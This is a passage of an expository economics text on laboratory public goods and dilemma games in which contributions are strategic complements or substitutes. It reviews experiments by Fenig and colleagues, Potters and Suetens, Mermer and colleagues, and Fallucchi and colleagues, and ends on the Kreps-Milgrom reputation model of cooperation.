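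g = k × M, with k = [(n − 1) ÷ (β^(−ρ/(1 − ρ)) − 1)]^(1/ρ).

If k × M comes to more than 20, the player gives all 20 tokens.

The generalised mean equals the ordinary average when the others all give the same amount, and is lower when they don't. Two partners who give 20 and one who gives nothing have an ordinary average of 13.3, but at ρ = 0.58 their generalised mean is 9.9. One free rider therefore lowers a selfish player's best response from 20 tokens to about 13. At ρ = 0.54, the best response in the same case is still 20.

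The value of k determines the equilibria. If everyone gives the same amount, M equals that amount, and each player wants to give k times as much. When k is below 1, each player wants to give less than the others, so zero is the only equilibrium. When k is above 1, each player wants to give more than the others until they run out of tokens, so zero and full contribution are both equilibria. Unequal contributions cannot be an equilibrium in either case, because the largest contributor would want to cut back when k is below 1, and the smallest would want to give more when k is above 1.

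The constant k passes 1 when ρ equals ln n ÷ ln(n ÷ β), which is ln 4 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.602. When everyone gives equally, the return on a player's last token, β × n^((1 − ρ)/ρ), passes 1 at the same value of ρ.

| ρ | k | Return on the last token when all give the same | Equilibrium contributions | Earnings per player if all give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0 | 58.0 |
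| 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0 | 67.5 |
| 0.58 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0 and 20 | 87.3 |
| 0.54 | 2.26 | 1.30 | 0 and 20 | 104.2 |

### Reaching zero without a dominant choice

In the linear game a selfish player can ignore the others, because contributing zero is best whatever they do. At ρ = 0.65 zero is best only if the others also give zero, so the player has to predict what they will give.

Even if the other three players give 20 tokens each, the best response is 10.8, so no selfish player should give more than that. A player who knows that the others realise this expects at most 10.8 from each of them, and should give at most 5.8. If the others have taken that step too, the limit falls to 3.1, and further steps lower it to 1.7, 0.9 and so on towards zero. At ρ = 0.70 the limit falls faster, and the first three steps bring it to 5.4, 1.5 and 0.4.

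Each step requires another layer of knowledge about the others' selfishness and reasoning. A player needs no such knowledge in the last round of the linear game, but needs many layers of it for the last round alone when ρ = 0.65. A perfectly selfish player who doubts that the others have reasoned beyond the first step could sensibly give 5 tokens even in the final round. When complementarity is below the threshold, the predicted contribution is still zero, but that prediction depends on much stronger assumptions than in the linear game.

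Players might learn to contribute zero from experience instead. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives the best response to what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 5.4, 2.9, 1.6 and then 0.8 tokens by round five. A game of 20 rounds therefore leaves plenty of time for this kind of learning.

### The experiment

Fenig and colleagues ran 11 sessions at the University of British Columbia in 2015 and 2017. Each session had 16 students, who played a single version of the game. The instructions announced 20 rounds. A computer formed new groups of four every round, so each student met any other student in only four rounds and no group played together twice. After each round, the students saw their own earnings and what each of their three partners had given. At the end, they received their earnings from one randomly drawn round.

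The non-linear payoffs were too hard to calculate mentally, and the instructions described them in words instead of giving the formula. An on-screen calculator showed the students what they would earn for any contributions they entered for themselves and their partners. Before the game started, they practised with the calculator and answered 19 paid questions about the game. The software recorded every entry, so the experimenters could see which contributions the students were considering as they played.

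These entries suggest that the students understood which version they were playing before they had seen anyone play. In the practice period, they entered contributions of about 9 tokens for their partners in every version. In round one, they entered an average of 6.6 in the linear game, 10.0 at ρ = 0.65 and 11.0 at ρ = 0.54. From round ten onwards, they entered 3.0, 6.8 and 14.9, so expectations fell in the first two versions and rose in the third.

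Contributions rose with each increase in complementarity. Over the last ten rounds, the students gave an average of 0.7 tokens out of 20 in the linear game, 3.8 at ρ = 0.70, 7.2 at 0.65, 13.9 at 0.58 and 15.7 at 0.54. The two versions with a full-contribution equilibrium had much higher contributions than the others, as the theory suggests, although neither average reached 20.

### Giving without an equilibrium to support it

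The result at ρ = 0.65 is the hardest to explain because zero is the only equilibrium, yet contributions averaged more than a third of the endowment in the second half of the game. In an earlier version of the study, *Complementarity in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy (2015) report that more than half of the contributions in those rounds were above 5 tokens. They point out that this can happen only if many players give well above their best response, because a selfish player gives only about half of what the others give, even when the others give everything.

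Part of the explanation may have little to do with complementarity. Lowering ρ makes best responses steeper, but it also makes cooperation more rewarding and reduces the loss from giving. If everyone gives the same amount at ρ = 0.65, the last token returns 0.84 to its owner, who loses only 0.16 by giving it. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had found that contributions hardly fell over ten rounds of a linear game, which has no complementarity, with a return of 0.75. Fenig and colleagues ran their linear game only at a return of 0.4. Without a linear game that returns about 0.84 per token, it is hard to tell how much of the persistence comes from complementarity and how much from the small loss from giving.

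The same difficulty affects the comparison across all five versions, because full cooperation pays each player 32 tokens in the linear game and 104 at ρ = 0.54. The experimenters adjusted the exchange rate so that full cooperation was worth roughly the same in dollars in every version, but this made kept tokens worth less. A player who kept everything when nobody contributed earned 20 Canadian dollars in the linear game and less than 7 at ρ = 0.54. The rise in expectations over the rounds at ρ = 0.54 is better evidence for complementarity, because a linear game gives a selfish player no reason to give more when the others do, even if contributing costs little.

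### Two kinds of player

Fenig and colleagues used the calculator records to examine which students gave too much and whether they knew it. The contributions that students entered for their partners depended mainly on what they had seen in the previous two rounds. So for each student in each round, the researchers formed every possible set of three partners' contributions from the six seen in those two rounds. They calculated how much the student had lost by not giving the best response to each set and, after discarding extreme cases, kept the smallest loss. If that loss was zero, some reasonable expectation about the partners could justify the student's choice.

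They then sorted the 174 students into two groups within each class of game, based on average proportional loss. They called the 114 students with small losses *Homo pecuniarius* (money-maximisers) and the 60 with larger losses *Homo behavioralis* (deviators). These shares may not reflect two distinct types of people, because the method divides any set of people into two groups, even if they differ only by degrees.

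| ρ | Average contribution of deviators | Most profitable reply to the average of all players | Difference | Cost to deviators, in tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1.4 | 0 | +1.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 6.3 | 0.9 | +5.4 | 1.35 |
| 0.65 | 9.7 | 3.6 | +6.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.58 | 8.1 | 18.6 | −10.5 | 1.27 |
| 0.54 | 11.6 | 20 | −8.4 | 2.14 |

All of these figures cover the last ten rounds. Deviators gave more than the most profitable amount in the three versions where zero is the only equilibrium, and less in the two where full contribution is also an equilibrium. Fenig and colleagues attribute the excess to altruism or the pleasure of giving, and the shortfall to competitiveness, since a player who gives slightly less than three generous partners earns more than any of them.

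A modest taste for giving can have a large effect at ρ = 0.65 because people who give up the same small amount of earnings contribute much more than they would in the linear game. In the linear game, a deviator gave up 0.84 tokens per round and contributed 1.4 tokens more than a selfish player would. At ρ = 0.65, a deviator gave up 0.87 tokens and contributed about 6 tokens more. At the exchange rate for that version, 0.87 tokens was worth about 44 Canadian cents, and only if that round was the one drawn for payment.

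This suggests that payoff complementarity can sustain cooperation below the threshold without making it profitable. It flattens the payoffs around the best response, so deviating costs less, and people's existing motives, or even mild indifference to money, can affect their contributions more.

### Whether the deviators were confused

Students who gave too much might have failed to find the best response. To check this, Fenig and colleagues took the partners' contributions that a student entered in the calculator and found the best response to them. They then measured how far this was from the contribution the student tried out in the calculator and from the one the student actually gave. If the first gap is small and the second is large, the student found the profitable choice but made another one.

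They estimate that confusion accounts for 54 per cent of the deviators' departures from the best response in the linear game, measured relative to the money-maximisers. The share is 19 per cent in the two versions with weaker complementarity (ρ = 0.70 and 0.65) and 14 per cent in the two with stronger complementarity. Departures in the linear game were small, which makes its high share less surprising even though it is the simplest game.

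The figure of 19 per cent is probably too low. When a student had tried several contributions against similar partners, the experimenters counted the most profitable one, even if the student had entered it rounds earlier. A student who entered numbers at random would eventually hit a good one and appear to have understood the game. The comparison also covers only those who used the calculator, and students in the two weaker-complementarity versions did so in about half of the rounds. Students took an average of 27 seconds to decide in these versions, compared with 12.5 in the linear game and 15 with stronger complementarity, which suggests they found them hardest.

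Another reason to doubt the two motives is that the deviators' average contributions stayed near the middle of the scale in the four non-linear versions, between 6.3 and 11.6 tokens, while the most profitable contribution went from about 1 to 20. People who were unsure what to do and chose a moderate amount would produce the same pattern. They would look altruistic where the best response is near the bottom of the scale and competitive where it is near the top. Fenig's 2016 thesis, *The voluntary contribution mechanism with complementarity*, provides some separate support for competitiveness. It found that emphasising differences in income could make cooperation collapse, whereas adding a minimum that the group had to reach did not change the pattern of contributions.

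Reciprocity is another possible explanation, but the effects of the payoff rule and behavioural complementarity are difficult to separate here. In the versions with weaker complementarity, deviators gave on average about as much as they expected from their partners, while a selfish player would have given 27 or 54 per cent of that amount. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told students that the group would earn more from the same average contribution if its members gave similar amounts.

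Matching alone would not have kept contributions up. About 39 per cent of students in these versions were deviators. If they had matched the others fully and the rest had selfishly given 54 per cent as much as the others, the average at ρ = 0.65 would have fallen by more than a quarter each round. Some students must therefore have given a certain amount whatever they expected from others. The estimate of full matching cannot show this, because the statistical model assumes that someone who expects others to give nothing gives nothing.

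### What changed between the drafts

Fenig and colleagues drew different conclusions from overlapping data in the 2015 and 2018 versions of their study. In 2015, they reported that average contributions moved towards an equilibrium in every game except the one with ρ = 0.65. Contributions fell towards zero in the linear game and at ρ = 0.70, and rose towards full contribution at ρ = 0.58 and ρ = 0.54. In 2018, the researchers found convergence only in the linear game.

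Between the two drafts they added three sessions to the original eight, one each at ρ = 0.70, 0.58 and 0.54.

| ρ | Sessions in 2015 | Average in 2015 | Sessions in 2018 | Average in 2018 | Implied average of the added session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | – |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 7.2 | 2 | 7.2 | – |
| 0.58 | 1 | 17.6 | 2 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
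| 0.54 | 2 | 16.2 | 3 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

The averages again cover the last ten rounds. The last column is calculated directly from the others, since all sessions had the same number of students. At ρ = 0.58, the two sessions averaged 17.6 and about 10.2 tokens under identical rules. At ρ = 0.70, they averaged 1.9 and about 5.7, and 5.7 is closer to the average at ρ = 0.65 than to 1.9.

Such gaps are not surprising, because students in a session kept meeting one another and a generous or cautious mood could spread among all 16 of them. Each session is therefore closer to one observation than to 16. The 2015 claims about ρ = 0.70 and ρ = 0.58 each relied on a single session. With the added data, contributions still broadly rise with complementarity, but two or three sessions per version are too few to say much about the exact level in any one version, or about whether contributions at 0.70 and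 0.65 differ.

The two drafts also measure selfish behaviour differently. In 2015, Fenig and colleagues split the students in each class of game at the median, so half were deviators by construction. They also classed 42 per cent of contributions in the versions with weaker complementarity as best responses, compared with 12 per cent in 2018. One added session cannot explain the drop, because the three original sessions alone would have kept the figure above 31 per cent. The 2018 draft must therefore have applied a stricter standard. *Piercing the "Payoff Function" Veil* (Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy, 2023) describes most players as choosing "close to" the most profitable action, whereas the 2018 draft describes them as maximising their earnings.

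### What regrouping means for backward induction

The students knew that round 20 was the last, but the regrouping made each round close to a single game, and no group could reward early cooperation with a better final round. The experiment therefore does not directly test backward induction over repeated play.

This makes the result at ρ = 0.65 stronger evidence against the selfish prediction. Players had little future cooperation to protect, although giving an extra token reduced their earnings so little that some might have hoped to gain by raising expectations in the room. The argument for giving zero starts with a prediction about the last round and reasons backward from it. If players gave 7 tokens in what was nearly a one-round game, that first step had already failed, and the backward reasoning had no basis.

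At ρ = 0.58 and 0.54, full contribution is an equilibrium of the single round, so high contributions don't show that players failed to reason backward. Zero contribution is also an equilibrium, but with k above 1, a group's contributions should rise from even slightly above zero if its members follow their best responses.

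## How a few cooperators raise the contributions of self-interested players

In the experiment by Fenig and colleagues, giving nothing at ρ = 0.65 was the most profitable choice only if the others also gave nothing. Some students gave more than was profitable, which made it profitable for the rest to give something.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1991), in *Responders Versus Nonresponders*, analysed groups that mix cooperators with best-responders, people who always choose whatever earns them the most. When a cooperator gives more, best-responders raise their contributions too, but by less, if contributions are complements. If contributions are substitutes, best-responders give less, which offsets part of the cooperator's increase. The same mix of people therefore contributes further above the equilibrium level under complements than under substitutes.

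In the earlier game, where the most profitable contribution is 4 tokens plus half of the others' average, four selfish players give 8 tokens each. If a cooperator who always gives 20 tokens replaces one of them, the other three raise their contributions to 11, because each then faces an average of (20 + 11 + 11) ÷ 3 = 14, and 4 plus half of 14 is 11. The group's total rises from 32 to 53 tokens. Of the 21 extra tokens, 12 come from the cooperator and 9 from the selfish players.

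In a game of substitutes, suppose a selfish player's most profitable contribution is 12 tokens minus half of the others' average. Four selfish players again give 8 each. If a cooperator who gives 20 replaces one of them, the other three cut their contributions to 6.5, and the total rises only from 32 to 39.5. In the linear game, selfish players give nothing with or without a cooperator, so a cooperator adds exactly their own tokens to the total.

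The effect grows quickly as the best response becomes steeper, because selfish players also respond to one another. If the best response rises by *s* tokens for each extra token in the others' average, each of the three selfish players ends up giving *s* ÷ (3 − 2*s*) more for each extra token from the cooperator. Together they add 0.75 tokens when *s* is 0.5, and 2.25 when *s* is 0.9.

Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why some groups behave as if everyone were selfish and others do not. A cooperative minority can produce a cooperative outcome if its behaviour gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. They also point out that a selfish minority can, in the same way, lead a cooperative majority to cooperate less. In the complements example, if the fourth player gives nothing, the three best-responders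 cut their contributions from 8 tokens to 6.

### One cooperator and one best-responder

Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, tested the argument with 110 students at Tilburg University. They put the students in 55 fixed pairs and announced 30 paid rounds. In each round both partners chose a number from 0 to 28, with a payoff table and an on-screen calculator to help them. The instructions did not mention contributions, but the numbers worked like them, since a higher number always helped the partner and beyond a certain point cost the person who chose it. (For half of the pairs the scale ran the other way, with lower numbers helping the partner. This made no reliable difference, and all numbers here are on the first scale.)

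Twenty-eight pairs played a game of complements and 27 played a game of substitutes. In both games, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both partners to choose 14, so backward induction predicts 14 in every round. A pair earns the most in total if both partners choose 25.5. Potters and Suetens set the payoffs so that the two games matched in most other respects.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
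|---|---|---|
| Change in the best response when the partner adds 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Points for each partner if both choose 14 | 27.71 | 27.71 |
| Points for each partner if both choose 25.5 | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| Best response to a partner who chooses 25.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Points from that best response | 60.14 | 60.14 |

Suppose one partner always chooses 25.5, the joint optimum, and the other always best-responds. If the second partner ignored the first and stayed at the equilibrium choice of 14, the pair's average would be 50 per cent of the way from the equilibrium to the joint optimum. Under complements the best-responder chooses 17.4, which raises the average to about 21.5, or 65 per cent of the way. Under substitutes the best-responder chooses 10.6, and the pair gets only 35 per cent of the way.

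Under complements, a player can sometimes gain by leading even if the partner is selfish. With these payoffs, a player who moves from 14 to about 15.6 draws the partner up to about 14.5 and earns roughly 0.6 points more than at the equilibrium. The gain disappears if the player moves to about 17.2, and a player who goes all the way to 25.5 loses heavily unless the partner eventually does the same. Under substitutes, any move above 14 loses money because the partner responds by lowering their own choice. Self-interest can therefore explain a small first move under complements, but it can hardly explain a jump to full cooperation.

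### How the 55 pairs played

Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale where 0 means the pair's average is at the equilibrium and 1 means it is at the joint optimum. Cooperation averaged 0.45 over the 30 rounds under complements and 0.20 under substitutes.

In each game, 11 pairs reached full cooperation, meaning that both partners chose a number within half a point of 25.5 and kept doing so until the last few rounds.

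| Rounds | All pairs, complements | All pairs, substitutes | Fully cooperating pairs, complements | Fully cooperating pairs, substitutes | Other pairs, complements | Other pairs, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 16 to 30 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
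| All 30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

Complementarity helped pairs reach full cooperation sooner, after 7 rounds on average instead of 14, but it did not raise the number of pairs that reached it. Once they had reached it, pairs behaved much the same in both games until the end. Weighted by their numbers, the pairs that never reached full cooperation account for about two-thirds of the overall gap between the games and about nine-tenths of the gap in the second half.

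This is roughly where Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument would predict the difference. Two committed cooperators don't need complementarity, since each has a partner who wants the same outcome. The best-responder's reaction matters when a cooperator is paired with a best-responder, and such pairs should be among those that never reached full cooperation. But Potters and Suetens sorted the pairs by how they ended up, so they could not tell directly which pairs were of this kind.

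The players' reactions to each other give more direct evidence. Among the pairs that never reached full cooperation, when one partner's number rose by 1 under complements, the other's rose by about 0.28 in the next round, close to the 0.30 that pure best-responding would give. Under substitutes, pure best-responding would give −0.30, but the estimate was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. So the selfish partners followed as expected under complements, but players don't seem to have offset their partners' moves much under substitutes.

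Under substitutes, a player has a financial reason to offset a partner's changes but may also want to return a favour or a slight. Potters and Suetens suggest that this reciprocity cancelled the offsetting. Under complements, both motives lead the player to follow the partner. Across all pairs, players followed their partners' changes in both games, by 0.14 under substitutes and 0.31 under complements. Part of the advantage of complements may therefore be that reciprocity reinforces the financial incentive instead of opposing it.

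The negative averages under substitutes need another explanation. A cooperator who chooses above 14 and a best-responder always average more than 14, and two best-responders settle at 14, so neither pairing can keep the average below 14. Some players may have been spiteful, choosing numbers that put them as far ahead of their partners as possible, even if that lowered their own payoffs.

Potters and Suetens simulated pairs to see whether a mixture of such motives could produce their results. They assumed that about 63 per cent of players were cooperators, so that 40 per cent of pairs would contain two, matching the share that had reached full cooperation in the experiment. About 47 per cent of pairs would contain one cooperator, and the rest none. Cooperators tried full cooperation more often after a partner had responded well to it. Non-cooperators played their best response three-quarters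 of the time and were otherwise spiteful.

The simulated pairs behaved much like the real ones. Potters and Suetens had fitted the share of cooperators to the data, so this match shows only that the mechanism could be responsible. But the simulation suggests why complements halved the time to full cooperation. Even cooperators sometimes play a best response instead of cooperating. The best response to 25.5 is 17.4 with complements and 10.6 with substitutes, so it looks friendlier with complements. The partner is then more willing to try 25.5 again, and the two are more likely to choose it in the same round.

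There was still an end-game effect. Fully cooperating pairs under complements fell from an average of 0.93 in the second half to 0.23 in the last round. Potters and Suetens take this as a sign that the pairs' cooperation was largely strategic. Reuben and Suetens (2011) found that strategic motives, such as keeping a partner willing to cooperate, were also the most common in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

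The last-round average of 0.12 under complements is not good evidence of lasting goodwill either. Under complements, if both partners expect the other to choose 25.5 again and both try to exploit this, each chooses 17.4, which puts the pair at 0.30. The same plan puts the pair at −0.30 under substitutes. So the last round can look more cooperative under complements even when all players are trying to exploit their partners.

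### Making the selfish reply more profitable

Fenig and colleagues' results at ρ = 0.65 do not show whether complementarity sustained contributions or people gave because giving reduced their earnings so little. Potters and Suetens (2020), in *Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity*, varied these two factors separately, although in pairs instead of groups of four. Students in Copenhagen played 30 announced rounds in fixed pairs and chose numbers from 0 to 10. In the only equilibrium, both partners chose 2 and earned 76.6 points each. The pair did best when both chose 8, which earned them 117.3 points each. These payoffs were the same in all four versions of the game.

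A player who missed the best response by one unit lost 1 point in two versions and 4 points in the other two. If people cooperate because departing from the best response loses them few points, the higher penalty should reduce cooperation. The best response rose by either 0.2 or 0.6 for each unit the partner added.

| Slope of the best response | Loss from missing it by one unit | Best response to 8 | Average choice in round one | Average choice over all rounds | Share of rounds in which a pair was near full cooperation |
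|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 point | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1 point | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 4 points | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 31% |

When the slope stayed at 0.2, the higher penalty raised the share of choices that were exact best responses to the partner's previous choice from 4 to 24 per cent. The average choice fell only from 3.7 to 3.3, which could easily be due to chance. It was already not far above the equilibrium, so it had little room to fall.

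The slope made a much larger difference. The first and last rows of the table give the most informative comparison, because exploiting a partner who chose 8 earned 140.4 points in both versions and the exploited partner earned almost the same in both (59.0 and 60.1). Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the average choice from 3.7 to 5.6, even though the same departure from the best response now lost a player four times as many points. Small losses from such departures therefore cannot explain the increase.

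The version with a slope of 0.6 and the lower penalty is harder to interpret because cooperating was both safer and less tempting to abandon than in the other versions. A player who exploited a cooperator earned only 123.1 points, and the exploited cooperator still earned 98.1. Each version also had only 10 to 14 pairs, enough to detect a large effect of the slope but not to measure it precisely.

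Following a partner's lead is only part of the explanation, because first-round choices averaged 6.6 in the last row and 4.6 in the first, before anyone had seen a partner's choice. The 6.6 average suggests that many players were already aiming for joint cooperation. Trying to work out how a partner would reason could explain why players started higher in the last row, but not why they started as high as 6.6. Someone who expects the partner to pick at random, and so to choose 5 on average, should choose 3.8 when the slope is 0.6 and 2.6 when it is 0.2. Further steps of this reasoning lower those choices to 3.1 and 2.1.

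In the version with a slope of 0.6 and the lower penalty, players began at 5.0, close to the 4.6 in the first row. But they averaged 5.4 over the whole game, compared with 3.7 in the first row. Most of the difference here developed as partners reacted to each other.

These results weaken the idea that low costs alone sustained contributions in Fenig and colleagues' game, but they don't rule it out, because the pairs in Copenhagen stayed together, whereas Fenig and colleagues regrouped their players every round. Potters and Suetens leave open whether the slope would matter as much without repeated play between the same people.

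### Cooperating first when the end is unknown

Complementarity may matter less, or even discourage cooperation, when people have to take a large risk at the start. In *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016) reused the payoffs of the 2009 experiment in games of uncertain length. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so games lasted ten rounds on average. The 160 students each played at least 20 games and changed partners after every one.

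Without a known last round, selfish players can keep choosing 25.5 by threatening to go back to 14 permanently if anyone cheats. With these payoffs, the threat is strong enough when the chance of another round is at least 56 per cent, whether contributions are complements or substitutes.

Students started more cooperatively under substitutes. As they gained experience, the share choosing between 25 and 26 in the first round of a game rose to about 25 per cent under substitutes and stayed near 5 per cent under complements. Over all rounds of the last ten games, the share was about 40 per cent under substitutes and about 25 per cent under complements.

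Yet the average number over all rounds was almost the same, 19.1 under substitutes and 18.7 under complements. Students who were not cooperating fully chose somewhat higher numbers under complements, averaging 17.6 compared with 16.7, though this could be due to chance. Students also followed their partners more closely under complements. When one partner's number was higher by 1, the other's number in the next round was higher by 0.78 under complements and 0.58 under substitutes. The published version of the study, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), also reports that cooperation started higher under substitutes, but that players' tendency to follow their partners under complements later offset this difference.

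Mermer and colleagues attribute the slow start under complements to the risk of cooperating alone. The 2009 design matched most of the payoffs, but it could not match the payoff to a cooperator whose partner exploits them.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Points from choosing 25.5 while the partner exploits it | 5.89 | 10.71 |
| Points for each partner if both try to exploit the other | 34.90 | 18.17 |
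| Loss from having cooperated alone | 29.01 | 7.46 |

A player who chooses 25.5 and meets an exploiter would have earned 29 points more by exploiting too under complements, but only about 7 points more under substitutes. Most of this difference comes from what two exploiters earn, although Mermer and colleagues stress the cooperator's low earnings. Under complements, two players who try to exploit each other both choose 17.4, which is above the equilibrium, and do fairly well. Under substitutes, they both choose 10.6 and do badly. A selfish player follows a cooperator under complements because the best response slopes upward, and that same slope makes selfishness a safer choice at the start.

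Mermer and colleagues apply a stricter test of when cooperation should emerge, which Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo developed for the prisoner's dilemma and which accounts for the risk of cooperating alone. If players could only cooperate fully or exploit, the chance of another round would have to be at least 87 per cent under complements and 52 per cent under substitutes. The actual chance was 90 per cent, only just above the threshold for complements. Raising the lone cooperator's earnings from 5.89 points to 10.71 would lower that threshold only to about 86 per cent, which again shows how much it depends on what players earn when both exploit.

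The pairs in the 2009 study faced the same payoffs, so the risk alone cannot explain why complements helped there. Mermer and colleagues suspect that the results differ because cooperation begins differently. Players who kept one partner for 30 rounds could raise their numbers a little at a time and see whether the other followed. In games that might end at any moment, players had less time for this and often had to risk full cooperation in the first round. Complements help when cooperation builds gradually, because a selfish partner follows each small increase, but they hinder attempts to cooperate fully at once.

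Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018), in *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, found that players cooperated more when they could revise their strategies during a game of uncertain length, but only under complements, not substitutes. This gives some support to the idea that complementarity works through players' reactions to each other, since players who have committed to a plan in advance cannot follow a partner.

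It is unclear how much the known end itself contributed. The 2009 game also lasted three times as long on average, and its players played it only once. A long game of uncertain length might well produce the same result, and announcing the end of a short game might not be enough to produce it.

### How conditional cooperators respond to the payoff rule

In these pair experiments, Potters and Suetens, and Mermer and colleagues, had to infer from how the game unfolded who was selfish and who was reciprocating. Fallucchi and colleagues measured this more directly by asking 148 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other players, a method Fischbacher and Gächter had used for the linear game. Each student did this for four games without learning what anyone else had done.

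Groups had four members with 20 tokens each. In all four games, every token in the fund paid each member 40 pence. In the linear game, a kept token was worth £1. In the other three, each additional token kept was worth less than the one before, so a selfish player did best by contributing some. In one of these three, the best contribution was always 7. In the complements game, it rose from 4 tokens when the others gave nothing to 11 when they gave everything, and in the substitutes game it started at 9 and fell as the others gave more. In both the complements and substitutes games, the best contribution was 7 when the others gave 7.

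Fallucchi and colleagues could use this design to separate thoughtful matching from a habit of copying. If the others give an average of 3 tokens in the complements game, a selfish player would give 5. Someone who matches the others by giving 3 earns less than they would by giving 5 and leaves the rest of the group worse off. When the others average more than 7 tokens, matching them costs the player money but benefits the group.

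The researchers first classified the students by their answers in the linear game. Own-maximisers, who gave little or nothing, made up 32 per cent. Another 27 per cent were strong conditional cooperators, who roughly matched what others gave, and 22 per cent were weak conditional cooperators, who gave about half as much as others. In the complements and substitutes games, the first two types typically responded roughly as follows.

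| The others' average | Own-maximiser, complements | Strong conditional cooperator, complements | Own-maximiser, substitutes | Strong conditional cooperator, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 14 |

As Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument requires, the own-maximisers (people who gave nothing in the linear game) responded to higher contributions from others by giving more under complements and less under substitutes. The offsetting under substitutes is clear in this experiment but was missing from the 2009 pairs, perhaps because the students here answered without feedback and had no partner to reward or punish.

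Strong conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions almost exactly when matching helped the group, and otherwise chose the amount that earned them the most. They did this even under substitutes, where it meant giving less as the others' average rose to 7 and more as it rose further. Students who were confused or simply copied others would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Only four of the 148 students consistently gave amounts that left both themselves and the group worse off in all three of the new games.

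Fallucchi and colleagues explain this behaviour as compliance with a social norm, in which the others' average sets the standard and people feel bad about giving less than it but not about giving more. A dislike of unequal earnings fits less well, because it would also lead people to match low contributions and would have to be extremely strong to produce full matching. A warm feeling from giving could explain the pattern only if it began exactly at the equilibrium.

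Weak conditional cooperators, by contrast, typically gave exactly the amount that earned them the most in the complements game, and the researchers could not distinguish them statistically from own-maximisers. When the others gave 20 tokens, the most profitable reply was 11, slightly more than the half that weak conditional cooperators tended to give in the linear game. Their reciprocity therefore added nothing to what the payoffs already encouraged, so the effects of the two kinds of complementarity do not simply sum. In this game, most of the giving beyond the most profitable amount in response to generous partners had to come from the quarter or so who matched fully.

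Complementarity did not lead people to give more before they knew what others would do. In each game, the students also chose how much to give if they were among the first three members to contribute, before the fourth responded. Under complements, a larger contribution at this stage can draw more from the fourth member, yet the students gave 9.7 tokens on average, compared with 11.1 under substitutes.

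Mermer and colleagues had also found higher contributions under substitutes than under complements in the first rounds of their games. In Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment, the gap came mainly from conditional cooperators who had given little at the start of the linear game, and so probably expected little from others. These players gave 11.2 tokens under substitutes and 8.5 under complements, while conditional cooperators who had given more in the linear game gave similar amounts in both, 11.9 and 11.4. Someone who expects little from others has good reason to give more under substitutes and less under complements, so pessimism about the group hurts contributions more when they are complements.

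The strong conditional cooperators in this experiment also differ from the cooperator in the simple version of Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument, who gives the same amount no matter what the others give. In the earlier example, one player gave 20 tokens in every round and the other three gave 11. Suppose instead that the cooperator gives 20 only in the first round and then matches what the others gave in the previous round, while the others best-respond to the previous round. The cooperator drops to 11 in round two. By round five the cooperator gives 9 tokens and the others about 8.6, so the group is almost back at its equilibrium of 8. Complementarity raises the selfish players' contributions only part of the way toward the cooperator's, so a cooperator who matches them soon gives less, and they reduce their contributions in response.

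## Why self-interested players may cooperate until near the end

The selfish players in the last section's examples responded only to what the others were giving at the time. A selfish player who looks ahead may give more than they did, because giving now can keep others giving later. Such a player has a reason to cooperate for most of the game and stop shortly before the end, even if the only equilibrium of a single round is for nobody to give.

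### A partner who might reciprocate

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that self-interested players can cooperate until near the end if one of them thinks there is a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose a self-interested player and a partner each earn 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The partner follows tit-for-tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. The self-interested player can defect in every round, or cooperate until the last round and then defect, switching to defection earlier if the partner defects.

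| Rounds | Defecting throughout against tit-for-tat | Cooperating until the last round against tit-for-tat | Defecting throughout against a constant defector | Trying to cooperate with a constant defector | Cooperating pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 14 | 32 | 10 | 9 | 1/19 |

Compared with defecting throughout, a player who tries to cooperate loses one point if the partner always defects, however long the game is. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round gains the player two points for every round before the last. The temptation payoff of 5 does not affect the comparison because the player gets it once under either strategy, in the first round when defecting throughout and in the last when cooperating until then.

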